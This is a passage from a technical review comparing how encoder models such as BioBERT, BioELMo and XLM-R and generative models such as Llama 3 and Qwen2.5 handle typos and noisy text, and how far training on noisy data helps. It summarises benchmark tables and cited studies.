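A model that can learn to recognise damaged text may also learn to handle it. In one comparison, training on text with errors removed ELMo's advantage over BERT. Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2021), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings*, tested BioBERT and BioELMo, versions of the two models trained on medical papers, on finding the names of chemicals and diseases. They put one error into each medical term their software recognised, which altered about a third of the tokens. The table shows F1 averaged over four test sets, for models trained only on clean text and for models also trained on text with the same kind of error.

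| Test text | BioBERT, clean training | BioELMo, clean training | BioBERT, noisy training | BioELMo, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring-key errors | 55.5 | 74.4 | 83.4 | 81.5 |
| Swapped letters | 60.3 | 59.6 | 85.5 | 76.9 |

With clean training, BioELMo leads by 19 points on neighbouring-key errors, although it scores slightly lower than BioBERT on clean text (88.8 to 90.2). Here ELMo's smaller loss clearly isn't a result of a low clean score, which makes this some of the best evidence that ELMo copes better with at least one kind of typo. After noisy training, BioBERT is ahead by 2 points. It also moves well ahead on swapped letters, where the two had started level. (The paper's text places ELMo's advantage on swapped letters, while its table shows it on neighbouring-key errors. The advantage disappears after noisy training under either reading.)

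BioBERT may have gained more because Araujo and colleagues fine-tuned it, whereas they passed BioELMo's vectors to a separate LSTM tagger and probably kept BioELMo itself frozen, as is usual. A fairer test would fine-tune both encoders.

In Tao and colleagues' experiment, noisy training helped much less. They trained two BERTs with the same contrastive loss, but for one they replaced half of the training pairs with a sentence and a copy with damaged characters, so that the loss pulled the clean and noisy vectors together. With 10% of characters replaced, the ordinary BERT kept 52% of its clean score and the noise-trained one kept 59%. CANINE, which takes in single characters, kept 70% without any noisy training. Noisy training lowered BERT's decay rate from 8.4 to 6.2. With $A=1$, those rates would give retention of 43% and 54%, below the measured values, so they are better for comparing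 models than for calculating a score at a particular noise level.

Training on pairs with damaged characters helped only with damaged characters. Training on a mixture of character errors, keyboard errors and missing words slowed the decay under character noise slightly more, to a rate of 5.8, and preserved the model's robustness to missing words.

Training on noise doesn't always require changing the encoder. Heydari and colleagues left BERT frozen and trained a small network on its vectors to match clean sentences with altered copies. When they removed 90% of the content words from a sentence, comparing the network's vectors still found the original among 3,000 sentences 47% of the time, compared with 13% for SimCSE, the next best model. BERT's vectors must therefore keep some information about damaged sentences that a plain similarity comparison doesn't use. However, the training included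 the same kinds of damage as the test, and Heydari and colleagues did not check whether the new vectors work better on other tasks.

Training on noisy text seems to do little harm to performance on clean text. Araujo and colleagues' scores on clean text barely changed. In *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) fine-tuned three medical or scientific versions of BERT and one of RoBERTa on a mixture of clean text and text containing errors that a program had chosen to fool the models. On average, scores rose by 11.3 points on attacked text and 2.4 points on clean text. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) found that typos in the training data mostly raised the accuracy of generative models.

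Tao and colleagues' results for generative models are less encouraging. They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, to classify news and film reviews, with and without damaged characters in the training text. In two of the four combinations of model and task, the model trained on damaged text scored lower at every noise level from zero to 20% and higher only at 30%. In one of these, the larger model on news, accuracy on clean text fell from 76% to 72%. Replacing 30% of characters damages about 83% of five-letter words, which is far more damage than most real text contains.

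### Encoders and generative models in 2026

Many developers now use large generative models for tasks that encoders used to handle. *Beyond Clean Text* compares the two on Bangla news. The models must find the word that signals an event, such as an arrest or a flood, and assign it one of 40 event types. The encoders are XLM-R and BanglaBERT, which was pretrained for Bangla. The generative models are Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. All of them were trained further on the task, first with clean news alone and then with automatic transcripts of news broadcasts added. The table gives F1 scores and the drop from clean news to the average of the two noisy tests.

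| Model | Training | Clean news | Transcripts | Typed misspellings | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | Clean | 70.6 | 56.9 | 61.4 | 11.4 |
| BanglaBERT large | Clean | 68.9 | 58.3 | 50.3 | 14.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Clean | 60.6 | 59.5 | 53.7 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean | 57.6 | 55.2 | 54.6 | 2.7 |
| XLM-R large | Clean and transcripts | 71.2 | 69.3 | 62.3 | 5.3 |
| BanglaBERT large | Clean and transcripts | 68.8 | 69.4 | 52.4 | 7.9 |
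| Gemma 3 4B | Clean and transcripts | 65.6 | 65.4 | 59.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean and transcripts | 65.0 | 66.4 | 61.6 | 1.0 |

The generative models lose far fewer points, and the paper calls them markedly more robust. But XLM-R large still has the highest average on noisy text, with 59.2 after clean training and 65.8 after combined training, compared with 56.6 and 64.0 for the best generative model. As with RoBERTa and ELMo, the model with the smaller drop isn't necessarily the better choice for noisy text. The scoring may also favour the encoders, because it requires the exact boundaries of the event word, and a generative model can give the right word with a slightly different ending.

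Adding transcripts to the training data raised the two encoders' scores on transcripts by 11 to 12 points, but their scores on typed misspellings by only 1 to 2. This agrees with Tao and colleagues' finding that training on noisy text helps mainly with the kind of noise in the training data. The generative models improved on everything, including clean news, perhaps because they benefited more from nearly twice as many training sentences.

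The results also depended on which word was misspelled. With 40% of words misspelled, the larger generative models did better than the encoders when the event word was one of them. When only the surrounding words were misspelled, most of the differences were not significant, and XLM-R often beat the smaller generative models. A larger generative model may have learned enough variants of a word to recognise a misspelled one, but the encoders make good use of a correctly spelled word even when the words around it are misspelled.

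Llama 3.1 8B's drop is larger on other tasks. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), typos lowered its accuracy by 6.9 points when classifying users' requests by purpose without task-specific training. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), typos in just 5% of the words lowered its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, from 66.7% to 51.0%. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9% in the same test. The Bangla result is therefore weak evidence that generative models are robust in general, particularly since the models tested on Bangla had been trained on the task and the models in these two papers had not.

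Generative models with similar designs can also react very differently to typos. In the intent-classification study, typos lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score by 1.3 points and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's by 25.9. Both descend from Qwen2.5 models of the same size, so later training is a more likely cause of the gap than architecture. The exact figures are uncertain because the study used only one random set of typos.

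Instruction tuning, which trains a generative model to follow requests, may make it more sensitive to typos. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* that it raised scores on clean text but could increase the drop caused by typos. Tao and colleagues compared each model's predictions for the next word before and after replacing 10% of the characters, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 0.69 (the maximum). The predictions shifted more in the instruction-tuned version than in the base version for both Qwen2.5-7B (0.32 against 0.27) and Llama 2 7B (0.26 against 0.24). A model that makes more confident predictions can show a larger shift without giving more wrong answers, so these figures alone don't prove that instruction tuning makes a model less reliable on misspelled text.
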